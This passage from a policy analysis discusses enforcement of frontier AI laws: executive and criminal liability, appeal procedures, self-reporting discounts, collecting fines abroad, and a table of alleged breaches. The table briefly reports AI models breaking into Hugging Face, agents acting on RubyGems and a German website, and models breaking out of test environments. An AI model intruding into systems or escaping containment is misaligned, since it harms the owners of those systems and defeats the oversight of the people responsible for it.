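Personal liability addresses the problem that a manager who approves an early launch may earn a bonus for it while shareholders pay the fine. The law can require a named senior executive to sign each Model Report and confirm that it contains all the relevant results. An executive who signs a report knowing it is false should face a ban on signing future reports and a personal fine that the company is forbidden to reimburse. The duty to sign should fall on someone with authority over the launch. If it falls on the head of safety, a company could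 make that person liable without giving them the power to delay a release. The local representative should be liable only for their own conduct, or few people will take the job.

### The argument over criminal liability

Under Recommendation 8 of Australia's review of the Medicare incident, officials would consider two changes to criminal law. One would attach criminal penalties to "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The other would create a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", as quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has accepted the recommendation but has committed only to considering these changes.

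The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports the remark, which first appeared in the Guardian. The arithmetic supports Walsh's claim for the American and Korean caps but not in general, because a legislature can make a fine as large as it wants by basing it on turnover or on the gain from the breach.

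The proposed "failure to prevent" offence also wouldn't do what Walsh asks. It targets the company, which a court can't imprison. A conviction would lead to another fine, though it would carry more stigma than a civil penalty.

Michael Duffy of Monash University welcomed the government's attention to harm from AI, but expected difficulty in proving fault and in deciding which harms were foreseeable. *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the criminal lawyer Avinash Singh similarly questioned whether criminal law can deal with AI behaviour that may be unpredictable. The requirement of "reasonable steps" answers part of this objection, because a company that took them would not be guilty even if its model caused serious harm. But a jury would then have to decide what counts as reasonable testing of a frontier model, and experts disagree about that.

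Offences of this type already exist for bribery. In the UK, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The comparison is limited because bribery is already a crime, so the court knows what the company should have prevented. An AI model has no guilty mind in law and so can't commit a crime. The Australian offence would therefore need to define "harmful conduct" itself.

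Criminal liability could also make engineers less willing to explain incidents to the regulator.

According to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney proposed that, as in workplace safety law, unreasonable conduct would attract a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety could lead to criminal charges. This is a sensible division. Santow expected the civil regime to be "much more useful".

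A first law could criminalise only knowingly lying to the regulator, destroying records, and deliberately defying an order to stop offering a model. Prosecutors can prove these offences from documents and testimony, without a jury having to decide whether anyone could have predicted what the model did. Legislators could add a broader offence of recklessness once the regulator's standards have made it clearer what reasonable developers do.

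According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident, although Australian experts had called for charges (Information Age, *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). Prime Minister Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the incident would have breached the planned laws. The drafters will need to settle that question before they define the offence.

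### Notice, time to correct and appeal

A regulator that can impose a $1.8 billion fine needs to follow a fair procedure, and courts will probably overturn its decisions if it doesn't. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), the industry association CCIA Europe asked for stronger rights of defence in the Commission's procedure.

The final EU rules require the Commission to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase any fine. The power to increase fines is worth copying because it discourages companies from appealing only to gain time.

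The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Every request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission then has another five years to enforce payment. A small regulator that waits for the EU to finish its case will need a similar rule for extending its deadline, or the deadline may pass first.

Developers should get thirty days to correct honest paperwork mistakes, such as a missing page, without a penalty. This right should not cover releasing an untested model, because a developer could profit from the early launch and start testing only when officials noticed. A developer should be able to use the right only once every two years for each duty, or it will learn to file everything late.

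Discounts for self-reporting are hard to set because the reduced fine has to be lower than the expected cost of hiding a breach but higher than the gain from committing it. Suppose the fine for an early release is $300 million and one hidden breach in five leads to payment, so hiding costs $60 million on average. If confessing halves the fine to $150 million, the developer will keep quiet. If confessing cuts it to $55 million, the developer does better to confess but still pays more than the $50 million it gained from the breach. That is a discount of about 80%, which will look too generous to many legislators. A regulator that catches more breaches can offer a smaller discount. Article 101 doesn't list self-reporting among the factors that affect a fine, although it does count commitments made under a code of practice.

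Both the EU and South Korea began with a year or more in which duties applied but officials could not, or would not, impose fines. This gives companies time to hire staff and lets the regulator correct unclear guidance. The AI Office held informal talks with developers during that year and still regards such talks as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

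The grace period before penalties apply can differ by duty. A developer can register, keep records and report incidents from the first day, but may need six months to arrange a new evaluation and longer for an audit. The law should also specify whether the regulator may later fine a developer for a breach during the grace period. A fair rule would allow this only if the developer hid the breach or did not correct it before the period ended.

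### Collecting from a company with no local assets

Courts in the United States and many other countries generally won't enforce a foreign government's fines. If a Kenyan regulator fined a developer whose money was all in California, it generally couldn't collect the fine through a Californian court. When the Dutch data protection authority fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024, the company called the decision unenforceable and pointed out that it had no place of business in the EU.

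The easiest solution is to require financial security before there is a dispute. A developer that sells $20 million of services a year in a country could provide a $5 million bank guarantee when it registers. If it loses its appeal against a fine and doesn't pay, the regulator draws on the guarantee, and the developer must replace the money within 30 days or lose its registration. The guarantee should grow with local sales so that it doesn't keep out small companies.

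The regulator can also collect from people who owe the developer money. A court could order local resellers and business customers to pay the regulator what they owe the developer until the fine is covered. If these sales total $20 million a year, collecting a $5 million fine would take about three months. This works less well for individual subscribers who pay by card, although a payment company with a local office may be able to withhold the money. A local subsidiary should also be liable for its parent's fine. Otherwise, the group could avoid collection by having one company hold the contracts while another commits the breaches.

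These measures will not collect a $1.8 billion fine in a small market. If a fine exceeds what the developer expects to earn there, leaving is cheaper than paying. A high maximum is still useful if the company has assets in the country or other governments help collect the fine. But a small regulator should expect to rely mainly on moderate fines that it can collect and on orders that stop local sales. Countries with similar laws could also agree not to register a developer that has an unpaid fine in any of them after losing its final appeal, so that refusing to pay would shut it out of several markets instead of one.

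### Alleged breaches and fines so far

By early December 2026, neither the European Commission, California nor South Korea had announced a fine against a frontier developer under these rules. The table lists the main public allegations and official steps.

| Date | Law | Company | Allegation or concern | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | EU | OpenAI, xAI, Mistral | A Dutch privacy inquiry into election advice appeared to expose breaches | No fine; the Commission's powers began ten months later |
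| February 2026 | California | OpenAI | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework promised | OpenAI denied it; no announced penalty |
| July 2026 | California | OpenAI | Its models broke into Hugging Face | Officials said the law did not require a report |
| Summer 2026 | EU | OpenAI | Did not report its agents' activity on RubyGems and a German website | No finding of a breach |
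| August to December 2026 | EU | OpenAI, Anthropic | Models broke out of test environments | Formal questions; investigations reportedly in preparation |

In *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that the Dutch findings could trigger later scrutiny. For models released before August 2025, that scrutiny may not be possible until August 2027.

The Californian allegation shows that a penalty can depend on the wording of a company's own rules. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, said that OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity but had not applied the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence of this. A regulator would have to decide what the framework required before it could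 consider a fine, which would be at most $1 million.

South Korean officials believed in January that no model met the law's criteria, so there has been nothing to punish. The grace period for fines lasts until at least January 2027.
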